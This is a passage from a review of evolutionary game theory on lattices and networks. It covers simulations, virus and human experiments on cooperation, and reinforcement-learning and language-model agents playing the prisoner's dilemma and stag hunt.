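| P = 2, T = 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | About 0.35 |

With P = 2, the lattice had no state of full defection to remove. The reversal of the payoffs already prevents it, because cooperators in this model can invade a well-mixed population of defectors whenever P is above S. In the prisoner's dilemma (the last row), the lattice lowered cooperation from a half to about a third.

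In the remaining case, P = 0, a well-mixed population with few cooperators does end in full defection. The lattice clearly helps at T = 2, where a population that starts with a little over 10% cooperators reaches full cooperation. At T = 3.5 and 4.5, a lattice that starts with few cooperators keeps some, but one that starts with many ends with far fewer than a well-mixed population does.

The figures of 0.04 and 0.02 are also averages over 20 runs. If four of the 20 runs at T = 3.5 reached the usual 0.20 and the other 16 lost all their cooperators, the average would be 0.04. At T = 4.5, three runs at 0.15 and 17 at zero would give about 0.02. The averages alone don't show whether cooperators died out in most runs or a few survived in every run. Because players only copy one another, full defection remains a possible end state whatever the payoffs. The simulations support a narrower conclusion,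 that at low noise and with these payoffs a lattice often prevents cooperators from dying out when there are enough of them at the start.

### Viruses that spare their hosts

Kerr, Neuhauser, Bohannan and Dean (2006) used living organisms to test how location affects a commons, in *Local migration promotes competitive restraint in a host–pathogen "tragedy of the commons"*. The resource was the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, and the users were T4 viruses, which reproduce by infecting and killing the bacteria. Both lived in many small wells on laboratory plates. The researchers regularly transferred them to fresh medium and moved small samples between wells. In one treatment, samples could move only to nearby wells, and in the other, to any well.

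Two kinds of virus evolved during the experiment. "Rapacious" viruses displaced "prudent" ones when they shared the same bacteria, but prudent viruses produced more offspring when each kind had the bacteria to itself. The payoffs resembled a tragedy of the commons. Prudent viruses dominated when migration was local, and rapacious ones evolved when it was unrestricted.

When samples could travel anywhere, a prudent virus was likely to meet a rapacious one and lose its hosts to it. When migration was local, rapacious viruses mostly exhausted the bacteria in their own neighbourhood, while prudent viruses left bacteria for their descendants to infect. Each lattice site was a well holding a population rather than a single player, so a strategy could win inside each mixed well and still lose across the plate. The viruses did not need to recognise their relatives or respond to what others did.

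Most theory on disease evolution agrees with this result. According to the review *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, models generally predict less harmful parasites where movement is restricted. A harmful strain that spreads quickly soon infects all the hosts around it and has none left to infect, an effect researchers call self-shading.

The prediction assumes that parasites which exploit their hosts more also spread better. Leggett, Wild and colleagues (2017), in *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations*, used a different virus and bacterium, in which the fast killers outcompeted other viruses inside shared hosts but transmitted fewer offspring to new ones. They let the viruses evolve for about 20 generations in 24 sets of 12 wells. The fast killers did better when hosts were scarce, because reaching new hosts matters less when there are few of them,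 and competing within the current host matters more. Whether local migration favours restraint therefore depends on what a parasite loses and gains by it, and Kerr's result does not extend to every parasite.

### What Ostrom's commons have that a lattice lacks

Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems managed by their users, and identified eight principles common to the ones that lasted. They include clear boundaries, monitoring, penalties that start small and rise with repeated offences, and inexpensive ways to settle disputes. A lattice has some of these features built in. Every player has a fixed set of partners, so no outsiders can join, and players who copy their neighbours can see what those neighbours earn without losing any of their own payoff.

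Monitoring a real resource takes work. Li, Liu and Tu give a simple condition for it to succeed. If defectors are caught with probability γ and then pay a fine F, a player facing a cooperator prefers to cooperate when

$$\gamma F > T - R.$$

With R = 1 and T = 1.5, a fine of 1 is enough if users catch more than half of all defections, and a fine of 5 is enough if they catch more than a tenth. For cooperation to be the better choice whatever the other player does, the expected fine γF must also exceed P − S, the loss from cooperating with a defector.

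The condition treats γ as given, but someone has to decide to keep watch. Franz Weissing and Ostrom modelled two farmers on an irrigation channel. The one taking water can steal extra, and the one waiting further down can check for theft at a cost. Neither always stealing nor always checking is stable, so each acts with some probability. The waiting farmer is indifferent between checking and not checking when the cost of a check equals the reward for catching a thief times the chance of catching one. This equality sets the rate of theft and doesn't include the fine, so a larger fine reduces checking but not theft. Theft would fall only if checking cost less or catching a thief brought a larger reward.

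These two farmers also differ in position, because the water reaches one of them first. On a square lattice, every site is alike, and no player can take a resource before it reaches the next. The physical boundaries of a resource also do not always match the network of people who meet, as Lin and Weitz's instantly mixing resource illustrates. Neighbouring fishers who trust one another may limit their catch, but the fish can swim to a part of the sea where nobody does.

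The models also leave out talking. Players on a lattice cannot make promises, agree on quotas or expel a member, and except in a few models with joint decisions, they revise their strategies alone. Another of Ostrom's principles is that people affected by the rules can help to change them. In the public goods game, this would let a group vote on how to divide the pot, but in Li, Li and colleagues' simulations the modeller set the share that depended on scores at 40%.

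## What people do when they play on a lattice

The author of a simulation chooses the rule by which players change strategy, but people in an experiment decide for themselves. Researchers seat volunteers at computers, give each a site on a virtual network and pay them according to the payoff table. In each round, players choose one action, cooperation or defection, towards all their neighbours, and then see what the neighbours did and earned. In a control treatment, the computer moves everybody to a random site before each round, so players have the same number of neighbours but no cluster can last beyond one round.

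### Groups of sixteen

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, divided 400 biology students from Kiel, Cologne and Bonn into 25 groups of 16. Each group played 25 rounds on a 4×4 lattice, where every player had four neighbours. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each and two defectors €0.10 each, while a defector who met a cooperator earned €0.40 and the cooperator earned nothing. On the usual scale, T = 1.5 and S = −0.5. Players in fifteen groups kept the same neighbours throughout, and the other ten groups were the control.

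With these payoffs, a cooperator on a straight border earns €0.90 and the defector opposite earns €0.70, so cooperators would advance under copy-the-best. But among the students, the lattice made no difference. In the first round, 70.0% cooperated in the groups with fixed neighbours and 70.6% in the reshuffled ones, and cooperation then declined at about the same rate in both. The only significant gap appeared in round 4, and it was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of rounds compared.

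Copy-the-best matched about 62% of the students' choices at first, and the share it did not match shrank by about 4% per round. Many of the other choices were switches to a strategy that nobody nearby was using. Defectors surrounded by defectors cooperated in the next round 25% of the time. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 28% of the time, though this is based on only 45 cases. When Traulsen and colleagues simulated copy-the-best with this much random choice added, fixed and reshuffled populations behaved almost identically, because a cluster cannot last if a quarter of its inner members switch strategy every round.

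Even the 62% overstates how much people imitate. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) reanalyses the same 400 students' choices. The highest earner in a neighbourhood is nearly always a defector, so anyone who defects, for whatever reason, appears to be copying the best. When the researchers assigned players to random neighbourhoods in the data but kept each player's sequence of moves, the apparent imitation dropped only slightly. The fixed and reshuffled groups did not differ significantly in how often people cooperated, how much they earned (a median of €15.40 against €15.00) or how they changed strategy.

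### Larger lattices

Sixteen players leave little room for clusters, so Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, put 169 students on a 13×13 lattice. Each student had eight neighbours, a setting close to Nowak and May's model. Mutual cooperation paid 7 cents, defecting on a cooperator paid 10, and everything else paid nothing, which makes the game a weak prisoner's dilemma with T of about 1.43. When they simulated copy-the-best on a lattice of this size, cooperators either died out or took over almost completely, depending on the initial conditions.

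The students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 with reshuffling, and 58 with fixed neighbours in a new arrangement. Cooperation began above 50%, declined for about 25 rounds and ended the first stage near 20%. It stayed near 20% during the reshuffled rounds, rose to 32% when neighbours became fixed again, and soon fell back to about 20%.

In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues used the same payoffs with 1,229 pupils from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain, who all played over the web on the same day. Of these, 625 had four neighbours each on a 25×25 lattice. The other 604 played on a network where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. Both groups played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours and then 59 rounds with reshuffling. The instructions named the two actions after colours and did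 not mention a prisoner's dilemma.

Cooperation among people followed nearly the same course on the lattice and the uneven network, falling quickly from about 60% to about 40% and then slowly to about 30%. Simulations in which players copy successful neighbours had suggested that the uneven network would support far more cooperation. In *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), Realpe-Gómez, Andrighetto and colleagues fitted a model to the lattice data and put the final level at around 35%. Players with many neighbours did not cooperate noticeably more or less than the rest, though there were few of them.

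According to the experiment's supporting information, the computer also chose for anyone who took longer than 20 seconds, which accounted for about 10% of all actions. It repeated the player's previous action nine times out of ten, so its random switches made up only about 1% of all actions. That is too few to have broken up clusters that would otherwise have lasted.

### Does the order of play explain the difference?

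In both of the larger experiments, the same people played first with fixed neighbours and then with reshuffled ones. The phases with fixed neighbours opened with much more cooperation, which could mean that people see more point in cooperating with neighbours they will meet again. It could also mean that they had already learned to defect by the time the reshuffling began. The opening levels help to separate the two explanations:

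| Experiment | Fixed neighbours | Reshuffled | Fixed again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 lattices, separate groups | 70.0% | 70.6% | – |
| 13×13 lattice, same people | Above 50% | About 20% | 32% |
| 25×25 lattice, same people | About 60% | Already low | – |

Newcomers cooperated equally often in the first round whether or not they would keep their neighbours. So in the larger experiments, most of the gap in cooperation at the start of the reshuffled phase probably comes from players' experience. Results from the 13×13 lattice support this, because cooperation started far lower in the second fixed phase than in the first, although the rules were the same.

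Fixed neighbours still had some effect of their own. When the students on the 13×13 lattice got fixed neighbours back, cooperation rose from about 20% to 32%. It had not risen when the reshuffled phase began, so a fresh start alone doesn't explain the increase. Some players evidently hoped for a while to re-establish cooperation with people they would meet again.

The order of play matters less for the final level of cooperation. Students on the 13×13 lattice ended at about the same level with fixed neighbours as with reshuffled ones, whether they played with fixed neighbours from the start or after 107 rounds. The separate groups on the 4×4 lattices also showed no lasting difference, although 25 rounds were too few for cooperation to settle.

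### Moody conditional cooperation

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues looked for a rule that fit what the 169 students did. They sorted the players by how often they cooperated in each phase. In this table, "mostly" means more than two thirds of the time, whatever the neighbours did.

| Type of player | Fixed | Reshuffled | Fixed again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperated | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Mostly cooperated | 2 | 2 | 3 |
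| Responded to circumstances | 125 | 92 | 91 |
| Mostly defected | 26 | 36 | 36 |
| Always defected | 15 | 38 | 33 |

The largest group of players responded to the number of neighbours who had cooperated in the last round and to their own last action. Those who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many neighbours had cooperated too. Those who had just defected were unlikely to cooperate, and slightly less likely when they had many cooperating neighbours to exploit. Grujić and her co-authors called this moody conditional cooperation.

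Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, turned the pattern into a formula. If a share y of a player's neighbours cooperated in the last round, the probability that the player now cooperates is

$$0.38 + 0.62\,y \ \text{ after cooperating}, \qquad 0.15 - 0.10\,y \ \text{ after defecting}.$$

When half of a player's neighbours cooperate, a cooperator cooperates again 69% of the time, while a defector switches to cooperating only 10% of the time.

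The formula does not include neighbours' earnings. In the Aragón experiment, players saw those earnings after every round, adjusted for the number of neighbours, but the largest payoff difference a player could see did not help predict what that player did next. In Grujić's experiment, no student who filled in the questionnaire afterwards reported copying the neighbour who had earned the most.

The formula also predicts a decline in cooperation, though a much faster one than the real decline. If everyone in a large well-mixed population follows it and 60% cooperate at first, the share of cooperators falls to 49%, 38%, 31% and 26% over the next four rounds and settles at 21%, close to what the students on the 13×13 lattice reached. The formula cannot explain why cooperation in the Aragón experiment kept falling slowly after the first drop. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues attribute this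 slow fall to players who gave up conditional cooperation and became defectors. The number of pupils who rarely or never cooperated grew as the game went on.

Results differ on how people behave when their neighbours change. On the 13×13 lattice, conditional cooperators stopped rewarding cooperation during the reshuffled phase, as expected if they were reciprocating and no longer met the same people. But in the 4×4 groups, the moody pattern was the same with and without reshuffling. Group size may explain the difference. With 16 players, on average one of a player's four neighbours had also been a neighbour in the previous round, so cooperation might well be returned. With 169 players and eight neighbours, the average was about 0.4.

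### What looks like reciprocity may be learning

Players who look only at their own earnings can produce the same moody pattern. In the game with payoffs of 7, 10 and 0, a cooperator earns 7 for each cooperating neighbour and a defector earns 10. Suppose people repeat an action that earned more than they hoped for and drop one that earned less. With many cooperating neighbours, a cooperator is satisfied and keeps cooperating, and a defector is even more satisfied and keeps defecting. So the more neighbours cooperate, the more likely cooperators are to cooperate again and the less likely defectors are to switch to cooperation.

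*Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* favours this kind of learning over the copying rules of evolutionary game theory. In its simulations, too, the network made no difference. Realpe-Gómez and colleagues point out that players can work out their neighbours' choices from their own payoffs, so these experiments cannot easily show whether players respond to their neighbours or to their own income. They propose a third explanation, in which people weigh earnings against a social norm of cooperating, and the norm influences them more when they and their neighbours have complied with it. Their model reproduces both the fall in cooperation on the 25×25 lattice and how much players differed in their willingness to cooperate.

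Whether lattices help cooperation depends less on which of these accounts is right, since none of them involves people copying a neighbour because that neighbour earned more.

### Why clusters fail among such players

If players do not act on their neighbours' earnings, the higher earnings in a cluster of cooperators do not lead others to join it. On an eight-neighbour lattice with T = 1.43, a cooperator on a straight border earns 5 and the defector opposite earns 4.29, so under copy-the-best the cooperators advance. Under the moody rule, the cooperator, with five cooperating neighbours out of eight, stops cooperating with a probability of 23%, and the defector, with three, starts cooperating with a probability of 11%. The cluster therefore loses members at its edge about twice as fast as it gains them.

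Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues simulated 10,000 such players, mixed with some who mostly cooperated and some who mostly defected. They compared a well-mixed population with a lattice, a random network and a scale-free network. The average level of cooperation was the same in all four and depended only on the proportions of the three types. The network affected how earnings were distributed, but this did not affect cooperation because nobody responded to other people's earnings.

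Public goods experiments give similar results. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) had groups of 24 people play online on five networks, ranging from separate, fully linked clusters to a random network. The arrangement had no significant effect on average contributions. A simple form of conditional cooperation would produce this result. If everyone has the same number of neighbours and contributes the same fixed fraction of what those neighbours gave on average in the previous round, each round's total is that fraction of the previous total, whoever is linked to whom. Placing generous people together raises contributions among them but lowers them elsewhere by the same amount.

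Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested whether a network's effect on cooperation depends on how players change strategy. They tried seven rules for changing strategy in a reshuffled population and on five fixed networks, including real networks of e-mail contacts and of users of an encryption program. Each player had a probability of cooperating, which it could revise, instead of a fixed strategy. The outcome varied with the network under the four rules that compare payoffs (copy-the-best, noisy copying, the replicator rule and a form of death-birth updating), but not under the other three, in which players copied a random neighbour regardless of earnings, moved towards their best reply, or learned from their own payoffs. Learning from one's own payoffs also led to 30–40% cooperation, close to the experimental figure, when players'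 expectations lay between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

They conclude that network reciprocity is absent whenever people ignore their neighbours' payoffs, and that modellers should stop using payoff comparison to represent human behaviour. They acknowledge that the experiments do not fully exclude copy-the-best if about 30% of actions are mistakes. Their conclusion about networks is well supported for the prisoner's dilemma but does not extend to other games. In the stag hunt, players who choose a best reply also ignore their neighbours' earnings, yet a lattice changes the outcome when the two strategies start in unequal numbers.

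The moody rule is hard to generalise because its numbers come from a single payoff table. Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot know how the numbers would change with other payoffs. If cooperation earned players much more, cooperators at the border of a cluster might be less likely to stop cooperating, and defectors there more likely to start. The cluster could then grow even if nobody looked at a neighbour's earnings.

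### Stable cooperation on rings

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) argue in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* that most earlier experiments used payoffs for which theory predicts no benefit from a network. Under weak selection, the theory predicts that a network favours cooperation when b/c > k, where b is the benefit to each neighbour, c is the cost of cooperating per neighbour, and k is the number of neighbours. They tested this rule on rings, not square lattices. Each player had one, two or three neighbours on either side and could cooperate by paying 10 points per neighbour to give each one 20, 40 or 60 points.

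In the first experiment, 109 students at Yale played 50 rounds with two neighbours and b/c = 6, in sessions of about eight people. Cooperation remained high and stable when neighbours were fixed and declined when the computer reshuffled them. The difference was statistically significant in the second half of the game, but not by a wide margin (p = 0.039).

In the second experiment, 1,163 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, played in sessions of about 24. It combined k = 2, 4 and 6 with b/c = 2, 4 and 6. In the three combinations where b/c exceeded k, cooperation levelled off in the second half of the 15 rounds. In the other six it continued to fall. When b/c equalled k, players cooperated no more in the last round than when b/c was lower than k. Cooperators formed clusters only when b/c exceeded k, and in those combinations defectors no longer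 earned significantly more than cooperators. When Rand and colleagues reshuffled players at those payoffs, cooperation declined again.

Rand and colleagues controlled for b/c itself, since a high ratio might encourage people to cooperate on any network, and still found a difference between combinations with b/c above k and those with b/c below it. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 14.1% of the time when b/c was at most k, but only 5.1% of the time when it was higher. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation at similar rates in the two cases, 15.7% and 17.4%. Random switching in experiments therefore depends partly on whether a cluster is worth staying in, rather than being a fixed human trait.

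The exact formula for finite populations requires a b/c ratio of about 5.5, rather than 4, for 24 players with four neighbours each, and a ratio of 6 for 20 players. Sessions in the second experiment had between 15 and 34 players, so some of those with k = 4 and b/c = 6 may not have met the condition. Even the small groups at Yale met it easily with k = 2 and the same ratio.

### The lattice that met the condition

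To apply the rule to a prisoner's dilemma that is not a donation game, Rand and colleagues calculate an effective benefit-to-cost ratio. On the usual scale it is

$$\frac{1+T-S}{T-S-1}.$$

The earlier experiments compare as follows:

| Experiment | Effective b/c | Neighbours | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 people on 4×4 lattices | 3 | 4 | No |
| 24 people, public goods game | 2.67 | 5 | No |
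| 169 people on a 13×13 lattice | 5.67 | 8 | No |
| 625 people on a 25×25 lattice | 5.67 | 4 | Yes |
| 604 people on an uneven network | 5.67 | 3.13 on average | Yes |

Three further experiments on fixed networks also did not meet the condition. The 4×4 lattices fell further short than the table shows, because the exact threshold for 16 players with four neighbours is 7.

The Aragón experiment met the condition on both networks, but cooperation still declined. Rand and colleagues answer that it ran each network only once, which gives two independent observations however many people took part. They add that its players were at secondary school and may have experimented more, or thought less strategically, than older players. They make a similar point about an experiment by Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel with b/c = 5 and four neighbours, in which participants had to learn the payoff table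 by trial.

The first answer is formally correct but not very persuasive. On a lattice of 625 people, clusters had many separate places to form, and a cluster in one corner had little effect on events in another, so one run of that size is stronger evidence than one session of 16. Cooperation also declined in the same way on both networks. On experimentation, Rand and colleagues' calculation is a stronger argument than the players' age. It shows that random switching at a rate of 5.1% raises the required ratio for four neighbours from 4 to 4.99. The ratio for the pupils on the lattice in Aragón was 5.67, so a somewhat higher rate of switching would probably have raised the required ratio above theirs.

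But the theory behind b/c > k assumes that players copy neighbours who earn more, and the pupils in Aragón did not. Rand and colleagues suggest that people may pay more attention to payoffs when they know them, but the pupils in Aragón could see their neighbours' earnings too. Rand and colleagues also suggest that, without copying anyone, people may keep cooperating as long as they earn more than they would if everybody defected. In the donation game, everyone earns zero if all defect, and a cooperator with a single cooperating neighbour earns b − ck, which is positive exactly when b/c > k. That does not explain why cooperation declined in Aragón either, since a cooperator there earned 7 from a single cooperating neighbour and could never earn less than zero.

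### Reciprocity between neighbours

Ordinary reciprocity could also produce a threshold that rises with k. Suppose that a neighbour becomes more likely to cooperate by an amount g when all its neighbours cooperate rather than none, and responds in proportion in between. One player's cooperation then raises each neighbour's probability of cooperating in the next round by g/k. Over k neighbours this adds up to g extra acts of cooperation, worth gb, in return for a cost of ck. The player recovers the cost in the next round if

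$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{k}{g}.$$

With g = 0.62, the slope for players who had just cooperated on the 13×13 lattice, the ratio would have to be about 1.6 times k. Effects in later rounds would lower this figure, and neighbours who had just defected would raise it, because they respond slightly in the opposite direction. The exact threshold is uncertain, but the reasoning is the same as in the network rule. A player must act alike towards all its neighbours, so each additional neighbour raises the cost of cooperating and weakens the player's influence on the others.

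Rand and colleagues rule out repeated play as the sole explanation because earlier experiments with fixed partners had not produced stable cooperation. However, most of those experiments had a benefit-to-cost ratio below k, the number of neighbours, where reciprocity would not have benefited players either. Comparing fixed with reshuffled neighbours does not separate the effect of clusters from that of reciprocity, because reshuffling both breaks up clusters and ends reciprocal relationships. The results are good evidence that people cooperate more with fixed neighbours than with changing ones when the benefit is large enough, but weaker evidence that they do so for the reason given in the evolutionary models. A more decisive test would put different people on fixed and reshuffled square lattices, with several hundred players in each condition and a benefit well over four times the cost.

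### Separate decisions, moves and new partners

The rule that players must treat all neighbours alike comes from the simulations, and few real relationships work that way. A player who wants to punish one defector must also defect against the other three or seven neighbours, even if they all cooperate. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) argues that this makes the "mood" in moody conditional cooperation hard to interpret, because a player who has stopped cooperating may only be avoiding the risk of being exploited. It proposes letting players abstain from playing with particular neighbours, and notes that cooperation on fixed networks increased in an experiment where people could decide separately for each neighbour.

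According to Rand and colleagues, three earlier experiments found that cooperation rose when players could choose their partners by making and breaking ties. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues accept this as a likely exception to their own result, but caution that the experiments they knew of had involved at most 20 people. Cutting a tie punishes only the defector, and it works even if nobody compares earnings. Cooperation also rose in simulations where dissatisfied players replaced their partners.

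Moving on a lattice is a less precise remedy, because a player who moves away from a defector may also leave cooperators behind, and a defector can still move next to them. *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* reports an experiment in which people play on a square grid and can change their position. The payoffs of 8, 6, 2 and 0 rescale to T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, the same game as on the 4×4 lattices.

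### People in a stag hunt

In simulations of the stag hunt, triangles among neighbours help stag to spread when players copy successful neighbours but not when they choose a best reply. In *Coordination on Networks*, Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013) had people play a stag hunt on a random network and on a cliquish one, in which a player's neighbours were often neighbours of each other. Neither was a square lattice, but the comparison resembles the one between a random network and the eight-neighbour lattice.

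Simulations had led Antonioni and colleagues to expect that groups would reach the efficient outcome, with everyone hunting stag, more often on the cliquish network, but this did not happen. The players also did not simply choose a best reply to their neighbours' last moves. When Antonioni and colleagues measured how people revised their choices and put that rule into the simulations, the simulated players behaved like the real ones.

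## Learning programs and language models on a lattice

Most people in the lattice experiments did not copy neighbours who earned more. Some modellers have therefore replaced copying with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and comes to prefer those that have brought high payoffs. Copying requires players to share their strategies and payoffs, which *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes as often not feasible. A learner needs only its own payoff and whatever else the modeller lets it observe.

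Unlike a player who copies its neighbours, a learner can adopt a strategy that none of them uses, so a lattice where everyone defects need not stay that way.

### One update of a learning program

Many of these models use Q-learning. Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, placed 2,500 Q-learning programs on a 50 by 50 lattice and had them play a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.1 and S = −0.1. Before each choice, a program observes its state, which is the number of its neighbours that cooperated in the previous round. With four neighbours there are five possible states and two actions, so the program keeps a table of ten numbers. Each number, Q(s, a), estimates the value of action a in state s, including later payoffs as well as the next one.

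In 99% of rounds, the program takes the action with the higher number for its current state. In the other 1% it explores, choosing at random. After the round it corrects the one number it has just used:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

Here π is the average payoff per neighbour and s′ is the new state. The learning rate α (0.1) sets how much one round changes the table, and the discount factor γ (0.9) sets how much future payoffs count.

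Suppose two of a program's four neighbours cooperated in the last round, and its table holds 3.0 for cooperating in this state and 2.9 for defecting. It cooperates, and this time three neighbours cooperate and one defects, so it earns (3 − 0.1)/4 = 0.725. It is now in the state with three cooperating neighbours, where the higher of its two numbers is, say, 3.4. The number for cooperating in the old state becomes 0.9 × 3.0 + 0.1 × (0.725 + 0.9 × 3.4), or about 3.08. The other nine numbers stay the same.

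Defecting would have earned the program 0.825. With these payoffs, defecting always earns 0.1 more in the round itself, so a program with γ = 0 would learn to defect. Cooperation can be the better choice only through the term for the future. Neighbours choose simultaneously and can't react until a later round, but a program that keeps cooperating may have cooperating neighbours more often, and the higher values of those states then raise its numbers for cooperating. This fits Ku and colleagues' finding that cooperation was negligible when γ was 0.7 or less, however many neighbours the programs had.

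### Cooperation without clusters

Ku and colleagues varied the number of neighbours from 1 to 12, ran each version for two million rounds and measured cooperation over the last 10,000. Cooperation was highest with three neighbours, when a typical program cooperated for about six rounds in a row and defected for about 15. With 12 neighbours, programs returned to defection after a single round of cooperation.

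Their explanation is that programs with few neighbours learn too little about their surroundings, while programs with many have more states than they can learn about. A program with 12 neighbours has 13 states, and it rarely visits those in which most neighbours cooperate. This is plausible for large neighbourhoods, but there may be a simpler explanation for small ones. Each program picks its neighbours at random from the nearest sites. If it picks one of four, that neighbour has only a one in four chance of having picked it in return, so most programs cannot influence the player they depend on.

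The programs became more willing to cooperate as more of their neighbours cooperated, much like the people in the experiments. But cooperation here does not depend on clusters. Ku and colleagues saw no obvious spatial patterns, and a calculation that ignores the programs' positions reproduced how cooperation rises and falls with the number of neighbours.

Whether learning produces more cooperation than copying depends on the copying rule and the number of neighbours. These payoffs correspond to a benefit 11 times the cost. On the four-neighbour lattice, cooperators under noisy copying die out before T reaches 1.1 even when S is 0, so the learners cooperate more. On the eight-neighbour lattice, cooperation spread among Fu and colleagues' copying players once the benefit was about 6.7 times the cost, whereas the learners cooperated less with eight neighbours than with three. The contrast is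 sharper on scale-free networks, where players with very many neighbours almost never cooperated when they learned, although they usually sustain cooperation under copying.

Other versions of Q-learning do produce clusters. The 2026 review describes a model in which raising the discount factor made cooperative clusters expand until everybody cooperated, while the temptation to defect had little effect.

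Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025) showed in *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* that what the programs can observe also matters. Their programs played the weak prisoner's dilemma on a four-neighbour lattice of 100 by 100 sites and at first observed only their own last move and payoff. Cooperation was low and the programs formed no clusters, but, unlike under noisy copying, cooperation did not fall to zero as T rose towards 2. Mangold and colleagues suggest that programs learn that nobody earns anything if everybody defects. The weak game probably also helps sustain cooperation, because a player surrounded by defectors loses nothing by cooperating when S = 0.

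In another version, the programs could not directly choose to cooperate or defect, but could only copy their most successful neighbour or move to an empty site. At T = 1.4, cooperation vanished for nearly all combinations of crowding and speed of movement. It survived in clusters when programs moved slowly and filled about 59% of the sites, roughly the share at which occupied sites first connect across the whole lattice. When Mangold and colleagues added the option of staying put and changing nothing, cooperation spread to more combinations. Programs that chose this option settled around those that copied, shielding them from defectors.

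According to *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024), cooperation in a public goods game also emerged more easily among learners than under noisy copying, where it appeared only when the multiplication factor r exceeded about 4.59.

### Satisfied cooperators on a ring

Cimini and Sánchez concluded that networks do not help cooperation when players ignore their neighbours' payoffs. Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, found an exception. They used the Bush–Mosteller model, an older and simpler kind of learning in which a player has a single number, its probability p of cooperating. After each round it compares its average payoff per neighbour, r, with a fixed aspiration A:

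$$s = \tanh[\beta(r-A)].$$

A positive s makes the player more likely to repeat its last move, and a negative s makes it less likely. For example, if the player cooperated and s is positive, p rises to p + (1 − p)s.

Ezaki and Masuda simulated 100 players on a ring, each with two neighbours, for 50 rounds. Players began with an 80% chance of cooperating and did the opposite of what they intended 5% of the time. When the benefit of cooperating was six times the cost, players with fixed neighbours cooperated more than players whose positions changed every round. When it was twice the cost, fixed neighbours made no difference.

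The payoffs explain why. With the cost set at 1 and the aspiration at 1, players earn:

| Cooperating neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator, b/c = 6 | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| Defector, b/c = 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperator, b/c = 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Defector, b/c = 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

At the higher ratio, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earns more than its aspiration, so two adjacent cooperators keep each other satisfied even if defectors surround them. Reshuffling separates the pair. A defector among defectors earns less than its aspiration and drifts towards cooperation. At the lower ratio, a cooperator never earns more than its aspiration, so its payoff never reinforces cooperation, wherever it is on the lattice.

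Players in this model don't look at their neighbours' earnings, but cooperators still end up next to each other more often than chance would produce. This agrees with Rand and colleagues' experiments on rings without assuming that people copy. Ezaki and Masuda also varied the aspiration, the error rate and the number of neighbours k. At a ratio of 6, fixed neighbours helped over a fairly wide range, though less as k rose. They reasonably conclude that the ratio must be large relative to k, but they tested only two ratios, too few to locate a threshold, and did not try a square lattice.

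### Learners in the stag hunt

Most work on learning programs in networks concerns the prisoner's dilemma. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) instead models a stag hunt, with 100 Q-learning programs on random networks in which everyone has two, four or eight neighbours. A shared stag is worth 8, hunting stag alone yields nothing, and a hare is worth 2 if the partner hunts stag and 1 if not. All programs start out hunting hare and choose at random in 10% of rounds. Because the discount factor γ is 0, a program's estimate of each action's value is a running average of what that action has recently earned. The program therefore behaves like a best-reply player that adjusts slowly.

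Hunting stag pays more here if more than 1/7 of a player's neighbours do so. Suppose one neighbour has switched to stag and the others hunt it only when they explore, 5% of the time. The expected share of stag hunters among the neighbours is then 50% with two neighbours, 27.5% with four and about 16% with eight. All three exceed 1/7, so two adjacent stag hunters have reason to continue and their neighbours have reason to join them, although the advantage is tiny with eight neighbours. These payoffs make stag the risk-dominant choice. If hare were risk-dominant, the same programs would probably stay with hare, as best-replying players do.

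Learners without fixed neighbours face the same difficulty. In *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a simple learner playing against itself ended up hunting hare from most starting points, but a population of 200,000 learners that accounted for how their partners were learning ended up hunting stag.

### Language models in a human experiment

A large language model can play these games if a researcher describes the rules and the last round in a written prompt and asks for a choice. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated the Aragón school experiment with language models in place of the pupils, using the same 625-site lattice, uneven network and payoffs. Every site held a separate copy of the model, which was given its neighbours' last choices and earnings and told to maximise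 its own income. The prompt named the two actions after colours, as the pupils' instructions had, to make the model less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on the lattice. The models cooperated at very different levels, and altering a model's trained behaviour also changed how much it cooperated. Meta's Llama 4 came closest to the pupils' average, so the researchers used it for the rest of the study. The two averages are therefore close partly because the researchers chose the model on that basis.

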